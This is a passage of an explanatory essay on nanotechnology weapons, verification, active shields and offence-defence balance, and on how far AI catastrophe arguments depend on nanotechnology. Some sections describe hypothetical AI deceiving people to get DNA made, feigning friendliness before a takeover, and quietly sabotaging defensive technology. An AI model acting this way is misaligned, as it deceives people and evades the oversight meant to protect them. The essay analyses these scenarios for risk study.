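- **Body implants:** a ten-year moratorium on implants and other changes to the body that have no direct medical purpose.
- **Armed vehicles without crews:** a ban on reusable ones or, if that fails, a rule that a person must decide when to fire.
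- **Small robots:** a ban on nearly all mobile machines smaller than 20–50 centimetres, civilian as well as military.
- **Space:** a ban on all space weapons.
- **Chemical and biological weapons:** the agreed interpretations and inspections already described.

Most of these limits depend on features that an inspector can check by looking, such as a robot's size. An inspector can't tell from outside whether a robot's software lets it choose its own targets, and the owner could change the software after the inspection. Altmann therefore included remote-controlled vehicles in his ban, since an army could easily and secretly make them autonomous later. He would allow small robots for a few jobs, such as surgery, inspecting narrow pipes and searching collapsed buildings. Inspectors would carry microscopes to check for machines smaller than a millimetre.

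He estimated that the United States was spending four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology as the rest of the world combined. He therefore thought it could be the first to hold back, and could do so for years without falling behind, using the time to negotiate treaties.

In 2005 the armed Predator drone was an American exception that Altmann hoped to reverse, but Russia and Ukraine have since fought each other with enormous numbers of armed drones, many of them less than half a metre across. Altmann also wanted to preserve the treaty that limited tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe, but Russia left it in 2023 and the NATO countries then suspended it. A ban is easiest to agree on before armies depend on a weapon, and armies already depend on small armed robots.

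The campaign group Article 36 (2017) warned that nanomaterials could blur the line between conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction, and that some devices might escape existing methods of inspection. It asked the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons only to monitor and assess developments.

### Why inspectors could miss a nanofactory

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on uranium and plutonium, which are rare and take large plants to produce. A nanofactory would mostly need carbon, which is available everywhere. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that policies like those for nuclear weapons could probably control access to existing nanofactories, but that no current policy would effectively stop someone from developing one independently.

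Electricity use might reveal large-scale production, but perhaps not soon enough. Suppose inspectors visit a site once a month, and its owner hides a one-kilogram factory that can copy itself in three days. By the next visit, ten doublings later, the owner has about a tonne of factories. At the 200 kilowatt-hours per kilogram that Phoenix and Treder estimate, the first doubling uses about as much electricity as an American home does in a week. The tenth draws about 1.4 megawatts, as much as some 1,200 homes. An electricity company would probably notice nothing unusual until the last week or two, and by then the owner could have moved some of the factories elsewhere.

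Altmann concluded that controlling small, widespread technologies would require international inspections as intrusive as those citizens accept from their own governments, such as tax audits, safety checks and criminal searches. Companies would object because of their trade secrets, and armies would object much more strongly because they rely on secrecy. He thought that if safety required inspections too intrusive for armies to function, states would eventually have to depend less on armies and more on international law, with an authority strong enough to enforce it. He may be right about what safety would require, but governments have shown little sign of wanting such a system.

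Inspectors might do better to look for the research than for the finished factory. The people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought a sudden advance in APM was extremely unlikely to surprise a close observer, unless it came from a secret programme like the wartime Manhattan Project. They disagreed about how plausible such a programme was. So far the leading work on mechanosynthesis has been easy to follow, because CBN Nano publishes papers and files patents.

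Phoenix thought a secret programme could succeed in as little as ten years and give no warning. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), he says that a government could avoid notice by hiring less prominent chemists and physicists, since people might notice if leading ones stopped publishing. He had reversed his earlier position and come to prefer gradual, open development by hobbyists and academics, which would give society time to adjust and make a large military lead less likely. The drawback is that open development would teach small groups as well as governments.

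AI would make a secret programme harder to spot. If it did most of the design work, a government could hire fewer scientists, and the remaining signs would be laboratory equipment, orders for materials and large numbers of computer chips in use. Drexler's preferred solution is for countries to develop atomically precise manufacturing together and in the open, so that each can see what the others are doing. Jacobstein adds that better sensors could make treaties easier to verify, at least while the inspectors have better technology than the people they inspect.

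### Early restraint in biology

Biologists have already tried to stop a dangerous self-copying organism before anyone could make it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to make mirror cells, warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which might escape immune systems and natural enemies. The group thought such an organism was at least a decade away. It published a technical report of about 300 pages on the risks and recommended that nobody fund or carry out research aimed at creating mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed it would be safe.

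Mirror-image molecules could make long-lasting medicines, and chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell, so little would be lost by not building one. Phoenix and Drexler make a similarly encouraging argument about free-living replicators, which they say nanofactories make unnecessary. In both cases, it is also unclear where research should stop. The tools for making useful mirror molecules, for example, could bring a mirror cell closer, and some scientists object to restricting those earlier steps.

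The precedent of mirror bacteria is less helpful for other nanotechnology weapons, because governments have little use for mirror bacteria but would want a factory that can make missiles overnight. The warning about the bacteria has also relied mainly on persuading scientists and their funders. It has not yet been tested against a government that wanted the organism or an AI that did not care about the risk.

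Screening DNA orders is a more direct obstacle to the soft route. A laboratory that wants a new protein usually orders DNA that encodes it, and many suppliers compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In Yudkowsky's 2008 sketch, the AI relies on such suppliers, so a careful one could in principle stop it at the first step.

In October 2025 a team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft published a test of this screening in *Science*. The researchers used AI to redesign harmful proteins, without making any of them, and found that screening programs missed many of the redesigned versions. Before publishing, they worked with suppliers and software developers to update the programs, which then caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. They also restricted access to the most sensitive data.

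The quick repair helps against known dangers, but it would do little against molecular machinery. Screening compares orders with things already known to be harmful. A part for a new kind of machine might resemble none of them, and might be harmless by itself. Checking the customer would be more useful, although in Yudkowsky's story the customer is a real person whom the AI has paid or deceived.

The law on screening orders for synthetic DNA has been unsettled. A 2024 US policy required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed compulsory safeguards in December 2025. If governments find it this hard to settle rules for an existing industry whose leading companies support screening, they are unlikely to have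 good rules for nanofactories ready in advance.

### Limiting the AI that would design them

The remaining option is to control the AI that would design the weapons. Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The 2025 versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all covered helping with biological and chemical weapons and speeding up AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for cyberattacks. None of the three had a category for nanotechnology or APM.

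This is a reasonable omission for now. Testers can check a model's advice on a known disease against what experts know, but they can't do the same for advice on building a nanofactory, because nobody knows how to build one. Tests for biological weapons also cover some of the skills needed for the soft route, including protein design. And an AI that could develop APM with little human help would probably have crossed the thresholds for AI research first. The omission matters more for misuse, because a weaker AI might speed up a human programme and no test is aimed at that kind of help.

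Yudkowsky and Soares think no list of dangers would be enough, because a superintelligence that could not use nanotechnology would choose something else. They believe the only safe course is not to build one until people know how to control it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes an international ban, under which nobody could own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. In October 2025 a public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed safely, and strong public support.

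A ban on building AI that could design these weapons would be easier to verify than a ban on nanofactories. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and training a leading model takes a great many of them and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could therefore track chips much as they track uranium, whereas the carbon a nanofactory would use is too common to track. But as programmers find ways to do more with each chip, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller collections of them. The ban would also have to take effect before anyone built such an AI, and every country able to build one would have to accept the ban or be forced to.

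A limit on superintelligence would not remove the danger from people. A government could still develop atomically precise manufacturing (APM) over many years with AI well below superintelligence, then use the factories to make weapons.

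## Whether defence could keep pace with attack

If prevention failed, survival would depend on stopping the weapons once they were used. Writers on atomically precise manufacturing (APM) have proposed ways to do this since 1986. Nobody has built or tested any of these defences, so the argument that they would work rests on calculation and analogy, as does the argument that the weapons would work.

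### Active shields, NanoShield and defensive replicators

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler compared hostile replicators to an infection and proposed a defence modelled on white blood cells, which patrol the body and attack whatever does not belong there. His "active shields" would be a standing force of microscopic machines that find and disable dangerous replicators in the outside world. In a 1999 mailing-list message, Finney pictured these machines spread throughout the ecosystem, with more in people's houses and bodies in case any replicators got through.

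When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether anyone had studied active shields, Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Hanson antiproliferation method?*, replied that natural immune systems work fairly well but use a lot of energy. He therefore thought such shields were feasible but unlikely to be perfect. An imperfect immune system is usually good enough for a species, because a disease that kills some members leaves others alive, but a shield against replicators that could eat anything would have only one biosphere to protect.

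The Lifeboat Foundation calls its version NanoShield. Michael Vassar and Robert Freitas wrote the proposal in 2006, partly in response to Freitas's work on ecophagy. When the Lifeboat Foundation (2008) launched a fund for the programme, its spokesperson spoke of laser platforms in orbit and "massive utility fog curtains". Utility fog is a proposed swarm of tiny robots that link arms to form a solid barrier. But he said the foundation would not pay for either the platforms or the curtains in the near future. The foundation's immediate aim was to fund Freitas's study of copying errors at room temperature.

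Some proponents think a shield would need its own replicators. Ray Kurzweil made this case over dinner to Brad Templeton of the Foresight Institute. Templeton disagreed in *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers* (2005). He pointed out that red blood cells do not copy themselves and are made by bone marrow. A defensive machine built in a factory would not have to carry copying equipment or its own blueprint. It could run on stored fuel for a short time and then stop working.

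Templeton supposes that a self-copying defender takes an hour to build another, with half the time spent on working parts and half on copying equipment. One machine would become a billion in 30 hours. A standing factory with a billion tiny construction sites could make a billion simpler defenders, without copying equipment, in half an hour. If the factory never expanded, the self-copying machines would overtake it after about 36 hours, so Templeton would let the factory add construction sites in an emergency.

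This is a good argument for factories over defensive replicators, but it does not guarantee that the factory would win. If the enemy copied itself as fast as Freitas's replicators, with a replication time of 100 seconds, one machine would become a billion in about 35 minutes. After an hour there would be about 4 million billion enemies and two billion defenders, so each defender would have to destroy about two million enemies.

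### The attacker's head start

Freitas's growth formula, M = M₀ × e^(t/τ), gives the total weight of the replicators in an attack that nobody has yet noticed, where M₀ is the starting weight, t is the time elapsed and τ is the replication time. His smallest replicator weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. If τ is 100 seconds, one such replicator and its copies would weigh about 7 grams after an hour (36 replication times) and about 480 tonnes after an hour and a half (54 replication times).

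| Replication time | One replicator becomes 7 grams after | It becomes 480 tonnes after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 1 hour | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 100 seconds, but new machines start work only when complete | 1 hour 27 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 1,000 seconds | 10 hours | 15 hours |
| 10 days | About a year | About 18 months |

In the fastest case, the attacking machines together weigh about as much as a one-euro coin after an hour. Defenders with a few grams of machines in the right place could match them at that point, but half an hour later they would need hundreds of tonnes.

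Against a fast attack, early detection matters far more than a large force. A stockpile ten times larger lets defenders start only 2.3 replication times later. That is less than four minutes if replication takes 100 seconds, 38 minutes if it takes 1,000 seconds, and 23 days if it takes ten days. Freitas's proposed fleet for cleaning the atmosphere would weigh 88,000 tonnes, but replicators growing at the fastest of these rates would outweigh it nine minutes after they reached 480 tonnes.

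The formula leaves out much that would slow a real attack. It assumes every machine always has food within reach. If only the machines at the edge of a colony could feed, Freitas notes, growth would be polynomial, which is much slower than exponential. In an hour and a half, a wind of 10 metres per second would carry the machines only 54 kilometres from a single release. By then 480 tonnes of them would be giving off about 480 gigawatts, roughly the average output of all US power stations. At that output they would probably burn much of their food, and people would certainly detect them.

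The formula also assumes that every copy works. Freitas thinks room temperature might cause too many copying errors. If it does, the attacker's replicators could not multiply outdoors, while refrigerated factories could still make defenders. But an attacker with a factory could release weapons that do not copy themselves.

Other omissions make the calculation too favourable to the defence. An attacker who released a kilogram of replicators instead of a single replicator would have 480 tonnes after 22 minutes. Defenders would also need time to identify the machines and design something to stop them. Kurzweil's essay *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* therefore holds that a nanotechnological immune system would have to exist before the threat did and catch stealthy replicators while they were still very sparse.

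### The need to guard everywhere

An attacker can choose where to strike, so defenders have to protect every place that matters. This helps the attacker more when the defenders are spread more thinly. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied what happens when both sides increase their spending by the same proportion.

One model is of a ground invasion across a border with ten possible crossing points. At most one unit of troops can usefully fight at each point, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength there to break through. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each side has one unit, the defender has only a tenth of a unit at each point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 in the fighting and gets 0.8 through. If each side has five units, the defender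 has half a unit at each point, and the attacker can no longer break through.

The other model concerns hidden flaws in software. The software has ten flaws, each side finds some of them at random, and the attacker can use only those the defender has not found and repaired. If each side finds five, the defender will have missed about half of the attacker's five.

| Effort by each side | Troops that break through | Usable flaws the attacker can expect |
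|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, extra effort by both sides helps the attacker at first, because there are gaps to exploit. Eventually the defender fills the gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this pattern occurs whenever four conditions hold:

- A defender that fully covers a place can stop an attack there.
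- With enough spending, the defender can fully cover every place.
- At some lower level of spending, the attacker can find a gap.
- The whole attack fails if it fails everywhere, and does real damage if it succeeds anywhere.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting, about one missile in ten gets through, or about 100 in an attack of 1,000. The ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Defensive drones can hover, coordinate and attack several enemies in turn, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think full coverage against drone swarms is plausible but far from certain. If nanofactories made both kinds of weapon cheap, countries might therefore become safer from drones but more exposed to missiles.

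Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens, the closest case to replicators, for later work. Whether defenders could cover every place against replicators depends on how fast the replicators multiply. The patrol Freitas imagined would make yearly inspections and use 10 gigawatts. Monthly inspections would need about 120 gigawatts, which a rich civilisation could supply, but hourly inspections would need about 88,000 gigawatts, more than four times all the energy people now use. A patrol might therefore cover the world against replicators that took days to copy themselves, but defenders would have to use heat to decide where to inspect for those that took minutes.

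Garfinkel and Dafoe also model a conflict as a single round. This matters for replicators because a few survivors could rebuild the whole attack, whereas a few soldiers who get past a defence achieve very little. The two authors guess that extra rounds would not usually change the pattern, though they had not studied this in depth. They also set aside the advantage of striking first, which is central to the fear of nanotechnology weapons. Their result is a good reason to doubt that attack must always win, but it does not show when defenders would have filled the gaps. Until then, an arms race would make everyone less safe.

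### Telling hostile machines from harmless ones

Nature is full of things about the size of a replicator. A cubic metre of seawater holds about a trillion bacteria and 30 trillion viruses. Freitas considered replicators on the seabed when their heat first became detectable. If they stayed in the bottom millimetre of water, they would be about as common as natural cells of similar size. If they spread upwards, the natural cells could outnumber them many times over.

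Even an extremely accurate shield would make many mistakes. There are about 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria on Earth, so a shield that wrongly destroyed one in a trillion would destroy five billion billion of them in each sweep. Losing such a small fraction would do no harm if the errors were random. Consistent errors would be much worse, since the shield might wipe out a species that crops depend on or attack the medical devices in people's blood. The human immune system makes consistent errors like these in autoimmune diseases such as type 1 diabetes.

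The machines' design might make defence easier. Diamondoid is unlike anything alive, so a defender could recognise it by touch or chemistry. If governments banned free-living replicators and allowed only factories, a shield could treat any artificial machine that copied itself outdoors as hostile, without having to determine its purpose.

Disguise would make defence harder. *Immune Machines* (Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit, 1991) suggested that medical machines could display molecules the body already accepts, so that white blood cells would leave them alone. Hostile machines might get past a shield in the same way. Approved machines could instead carry a secret code, which would be harder to forge, but machines that small have little room for a computer to process it.

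A weapon based on biology would be even harder to pick out. The engineered disease in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would look like any other microbe, so a shield that searched for artificial materials would miss it.

The shield Finney describes also raises a political problem. It would destroy machines that were harmful "or perhaps just unapproved", so whoever decided which machines were approved could use it against competitors or dissidents, even if it worked as designed.

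### Decisions that people are too slow to make

With a replication time of 100 seconds, the number of replicators would grow about 400-fold while a committee took ten minutes to approve a response. With a replication time of 1,000 seconds, it would less than double in those ten minutes. With a replication time of ten days, the committee could deliberate for a day and face only about 10% more replicators.

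The shield would therefore have to respond to the fastest attacks without waiting for human approval. Automatic defences are common, and Freitas gives firefighting as an example. A sprinkler turns on automatically, a larger fire brings in the local fire brigade and then hundreds of firefighters from across a city, and a forest fire may need bulldozers and aircraft. People could organise a shield similarly, making small local responses automatic and leaving anything destructive to human judgement.

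A fast attack would outgrow the automatic stage of this plan within minutes. Unlike a fire, an attacker could also choose to start in thousands of places at once and so overwhelm the local defences together. Freitas's comparison with fire is more convincing for accidents, which is mainly how he uses it.

Templeton adds that factories would be large enough to use radio, although the defenders would be too small. If one defender found a better tactic and got back to a factory, every other factory could adopt it immediately. But the network could spread a faulty instruction, or one sent by an attacker who had broken in, just as quickly.

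Automatic shields could also start a war. If one country's machines crossed a border in pursuit of replicators, its neighbour might have only minutes to decide whether it was being invaded. Altmann's warning about armed robots that operate close together would apply to these machines too.

### Weapons nobody has seen before

*Immune Machines* suggests that defensive machines could share a library of every threat medicine had ever encountered. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit contrast this with the body's immune system, which they say responds only to invaders that the same person has already met. In fact the body can learn to fight new germs, though this usually takes days. A shared library would still be an improvement against a known weapon that reappeared in another country.

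A library of known weapons would be little help against one that had just been invented. *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that AI's greatest effect on security might come from research into cheaper and deadlier ways of causing catastrophic damage. An AI that could design one new weapon quickly might also design a hundred, each different enough to need its own entry.

Defenders could try to capture a machine and study it. Bradbury suggested in 1999 that a machine might prevent this by taking itself apart when it sensed that it was being examined, and he thought it could detect being frozen or X-rayed. His view seems optimistic about how much a microscopic machine could sense, particularly if the defenders had millions of specimens and could try a different method on each.

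A better approach is to detect weapons by their behaviour instead of by a known design. Any replicator has to gather material, use energy and make copies, so a shield that detected these activities could respond even to a new design. A weapon that did not copy itself would give fewer of these signs, but the attacker would have to make every unit in a factory, which inspectors or spies might find.

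Defenders could also invent the attacks first, as Microsoft's researchers did in their test of DNA screening. The approach works best if the defenders' AI is at least as inventive as the attacker's. But it creates a collection of weapon designs that someone could steal.

### The shield as a weapon

A shield that could find and destroy chosen machines anywhere on Earth, including inside people's bodies, would itself be a powerful weapon. In 2000 Bill Joy called such a shield "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it".

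Freitas answered that blocking the development of defences would only ensure that the first attack succeeded. That doesn't answer Joy's worry about what the defence itself could do. Both could be right, in which case people would have to choose between two serious dangers.

Some designs would be less dangerous than others. Templeton's short-lived defenders could not copy themselves, so they could not multiply out of control. A network that only monitored the environment could not attack anyone, though it would be a powerful tool for spying. These limits help against accidents and thieves, but the owner of the factories could still make more dangerous designs.

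Sharing control of an active shield among many parties might reduce the risk that its owner would misuse it, because if no single government could direct the whole system, none could easily turn it on the others. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* calls this arrangement "multipolar active shields". But the separate shields would have to recognise and tolerate each other's machines, and if relations broke down, hostile forces would already be mixed together all over the world. Gubrud thought such mixing would make a surprise attack more tempting.

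### Richer defenders with a head start

People who want to survive far outnumber those who want to end the world, and they own nearly all the world's factories, laboratories and computers. That wealth would help them a lot if production grew slowly. If defenders had 1,000 times as many nanofactories as an attacker, and the attacker could double its factories every three days, it would need a month of unopposed growth to catch up, even if the defenders stopped building. The same advantage would last less than 12 minutes against replicators with a replication time of 100 seconds. Rich defenders are therefore much safer from an arms race in factory-made weapons than from the fastest imaginable replicators.

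Freitas argues that responsible groups should develop defences as fast as possible while others try to slow less responsible groups. By 2003 even Joy had moved towards this view and wanted to give "the good guys a head start".

A country that reached APM first would probably have weapons well before it had a full active shield, because such a shield would be one of the hardest things to build with APM and an ordinary missile would be one of the easiest. Some parts of a defence could come much earlier, because people can already sample air and water, watch for heat and store emergency supplies. None of these would stop a fast replicator, but they could give earlier warning of a slow one and would also help against an ordinary epidemic.

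Cybersecurity offers a recent example of giving defenders a head start. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Instead, the company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. In June it launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

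The selected organisations therefore had about two months before the public could use anything similar, and somewhat longer before attackers could run such a model without the safeguards. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that models anyone can download were six to seven months behind the best ones in cybersecurity.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model shows why it could be useful for defenders to have a new tool before attackers do. Suppose the tool lets its user find six of ten hidden flaws. If attackers get it first, they have six flaws to use. But if defenders get it first and repair the six they find, attackers who later find six of the original ten at random can expect only 2.4 that still work. If both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, the attackers can expect even fewer.

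It is less clear how much Project Glasswing helped in practice. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was uncertain. Defenders mostly need help finding and repairing flaws. Organisations outside the programme got no early access, and many are slow to install even free repairs.

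The comparison with nanotechnology weapons is weaker still. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can do the same for every human body or every cubic metre of sea. Defenders with early access to an AI that understood APM would still have to build factories, test their machines and spread them around the world, and six months might not be nearly enough. A company can also restore a hacked computer from a backup and learn from the attack, but a single defeat by replicators might be irreversible.

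Early access for defenders also depends on the developer being ahead of its rivals, protecting its model from theft and choosing to share it. A government that developed nanofactories in secret would have little reason to share them with countries it regarded as enemies.

### Whether defenders could trust their own AI

The hopeful case depends on AI helping defence as much as attack. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued a version of this in a response to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI ends up killing most or all of humanity. He examined the means such an AI might use, including biotechnology, hacking and persuasion, and thought its success was "far from a slam dunk", largely because defensive technology would improve too.

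*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that in this scenario AI would also produce the defensive technology, and the best AIs would all be allied with each other. If a defence stood in the way of a takeover, they could simply fail to produce it. They would not need to sabotage it openly, because a shield is so difficult to design that people might accept the failure as bad luck.

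The objection depends on the AIs being allied, which titotal doubted. People could encourage them to betray each other by rewarding any AI that exposed a plot. Courts and contracts might make that offer more credible than a promise from conspirators who were already breaking the law and lying. But the AIs would have to believe that people would still be able to deliver the reward, and AIs built by similar methods might share the same faults.

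In *We'd Lose*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs "a dicey affair", though they actually expect humanity to lose. Their case is strongest if every AI capable of designing a shield is hostile, because the defenders' wealth would then be of little use. The case is weaker if a hostile AI faces others of similar ability that really do help people.

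The problem is different when people misuse an obedient AI to build the weapons. Defenders can probably have obedient AI as well, and can then make full use of their greater wealth and numbers. They could still lose if the attackers had a long head start or a very fast replicator, but not because their own AI disobeyed them.

If defenders distrusted their AI, they could ask several others to check its work, including older and weaker models that they trusted more. This might catch crude sabotage. It would work less well for a shield so complicated that only a superintelligence could design it, because the weaker models might not understand the design and nobody could safely test the whole shield against a real attack.

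## How much of the case for AI catastrophe depends on nanotechnology

Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to lose to a superintelligence with or without nanotechnology. If they are right, AI would be nearly as dangerous even if every doubt about diamond gears and copying errors were justified. Nanotechnology once had a larger place in arguments about catastrophe, and people first feared it for reasons that had little to do with AI.

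### From a separate danger to one of AI's tools

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because the products of all three could copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, "but one bot can become many". None of the three would need rare materials or large facilities, so he feared that knowledge alone would let small groups cause mass destruction.

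Joy thought nanotechnology was dangerous in itself and would also help bring about AI. He expected circuits made from single molecules to keep computers improving until about 2030, when they would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. Physicists had convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. But in 1999 a friend told him that molecular electronics had become practical, and he decided that the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". Molecular circuits are very different from machines that build with molecules, however, and the 20 years passed without an assembler.

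By 2008 some researchers ranked nanotechnology weapons level with AI. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the guesses of people attending a conference on such risks in Oxford that July. These are the median chances they gave for several kinds of disaster before 2100:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
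| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| The single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| The single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |

The participants thought nanotechnology weapons were ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident to cause extinction, which fits Drexler's view that deliberate use was the greater danger. They also seem to have thought that if these weapons killed a million people, they would be unusually likely to kill everyone. The median estimate for extinction was a fifth of the median for a million deaths, compared with a thirtieth for nuclear war, though dividing one median by another gives only a rough guide.

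Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results cautiously. The poll was informal, and its respondents were interested enough in catastrophes to attend a conference about them. The analysis left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. The categories also overlap, since an AI that killed everyone with nanotechnology weapons would fit two of them.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treated nanotechnology mainly as something an AI would use. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online reading group, sets out the four stages of the takeover he imagined. First, researchers build an AI that can improve itself. It then becomes far better than people at skills such as hacking, persuasion and technological research. Next, it prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition. Bostrom's example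 of an opening strike was a biological or nanotechnological replicator that the AI had already spread around the world in amounts too small to detect.

He also wrote that an AI might take power through politics, financial markets or hacked weapons, without inventing anything. He expected this to be slower than building with machines that work at molecular speed. So even in this version, nanotechnology affected how quickly an AI could win more than whether it could.

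### Why other dangers came forward

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave AI with the wrong goals about a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, and engineered pandemics one in thirty. He included nanotechnology among other human-made threats that together got one in fifty, and gave no separate estimate for it.

RAND (2024), in a study for the US government, also left out nanotechnology. It assessed AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The only emerging technologies in the summary of *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the academic literature, are AI and engineered biology. Nanotechnology still appears in some specialist lists. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* lists it with better nuclear weapons, bioweapons and autonomous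 weapons as something AI might create.

The subject reached a much larger audience in September 2026, after researchers at the AI developer Anthropic warned publicly that AI might kill everyone within a decade. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, the centralisation of power, and AI that improves itself beyond human understanding, but not nanotechnology. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), written by the Associated Press, covered nuclear war, engineered disease and AI that evades oversight. It also included an old thought experiment in which AI turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories. That would take manufacturing far beyond anything people have now, so something like atomically precise manufacturing (APM) may still be part of the debate without being named.

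One reason for the change is that there are now examples of the other dangers. *How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026) begins with recent headlines about AI systems breaking into computers and creating viruses not found in nature. Nanotechnology's example, a few carbon atoms on a silicon chip, is less alarming.

Attention shifted from nanotechnology to biology and computer security, where researchers had more to study because they could test real AIs on real tasks. The shift is not evidence that nanotechnology weapons are impossible. Nobody refuted Drexler's calculations between 2008 and 2026, and the best mechanosynthesis experiments came at the end of that period.

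### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In 2025 three RAND researchers tried to work out how AI could kill everyone. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, mentions nanotechnology once in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, when describing the most extreme view that others hold. His team analysed nuclear war, pathogens and climate change instead.

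The team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but it might not reach isolated communities. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, though the team thought that much stronger greenhouse gases could, if an AI got enormous quantities made without being stopped.

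Vermeer's team also listed four things an AI would need for any of these plans. A working nanofactory would make three of them easier to get:

| What the AI would need | How a nanofactory would help |
|---|---|
| The goal of causing extinction | It would not |
| Control of the physical systems that create the threat | The AI could build its own instead of seizing ones that people guard |
| People who help it and hide what it is doing | It might need only a few, until the first factory worked |
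| The ability to carry on without people | The factory could make chips, robots and power stations |

The team left out nanotechnology, the technology that would most help an AI to meet the conditions. The choice was defensible, because they wanted to calculate effects and had real data on warheads and diseases but none on nanofactories. But it means their doubts about extinction apply to an AI limited to more familiar means.

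The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objected to this limit in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It saw no reason for a superintelligence to keep to three methods that people had already thought of. It also argued that an AI could take control without killing many people. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the population. Once an AI was in charge, it could cause extinction by any means and at any speed.

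The Dutch example makes surrender look a little too easy, because the Netherlands was already losing to a much stronger army and most of its people could expect to survive an occupation. An AI would likewise need some visible means of carrying out its threats. Still, a government or an AI could conquer the world without being able to reach every survivor, which makes nanotechnology less important to the case for catastrophe.

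### Rejecting one route

The argument for AI doom doesn't depend on nanobots, which are only an example. Some people mistakenly reason that AI doom must be implausible because nanobots are. Émile Torres comes close to this mistake in using "diamondoid bacteria" to dismiss AI risk.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, describes a similar mistake. Many people find stories about AI systems escaping human control implausible, and wrongly conclude that AI poses no existential risk. He is more worried that AI will help someone find a "recipe for ruin", meaning a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. His candidates are an engineered virus, mirror bacteria, and easily made nuclear weapons, which he thinks would threaten humanity mainly by starting larger wars. He does not claim that any such recipe is known today.

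The argument depends less on any one route to catastrophe if there are several. Suppose there are five, including nanotechnology, each with an independent 10% chance of leading to catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Ruling out nanotechnology would lower that to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, so most of the danger would remain.

Real routes are not independent. If all five required an AI to hide its preparations, and it had only a 50% chance of succeeding, both totals would be halved. Dividing a risk into many parts also makes it easy to overestimate, because each part seems to deserve at least a few per cent. Sandberg and Bostrom warned about this "unpacking bias" in their own survey.

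How much the other routes suffer depends on why someone rejects nanotechnology:

| Reason for rejecting it | Effect on the other routes |
|---|---|
| Stiff molecular machines would overheat or lose their shape | Almost none |
| Experiments would take too long | New organisms would be slower to develop too, though biologists start with working ones; hacking would hardly suffer |
| Someone would notice the project | Secret laboratories and robot factories would be riskier; persuasion and hacking less so |
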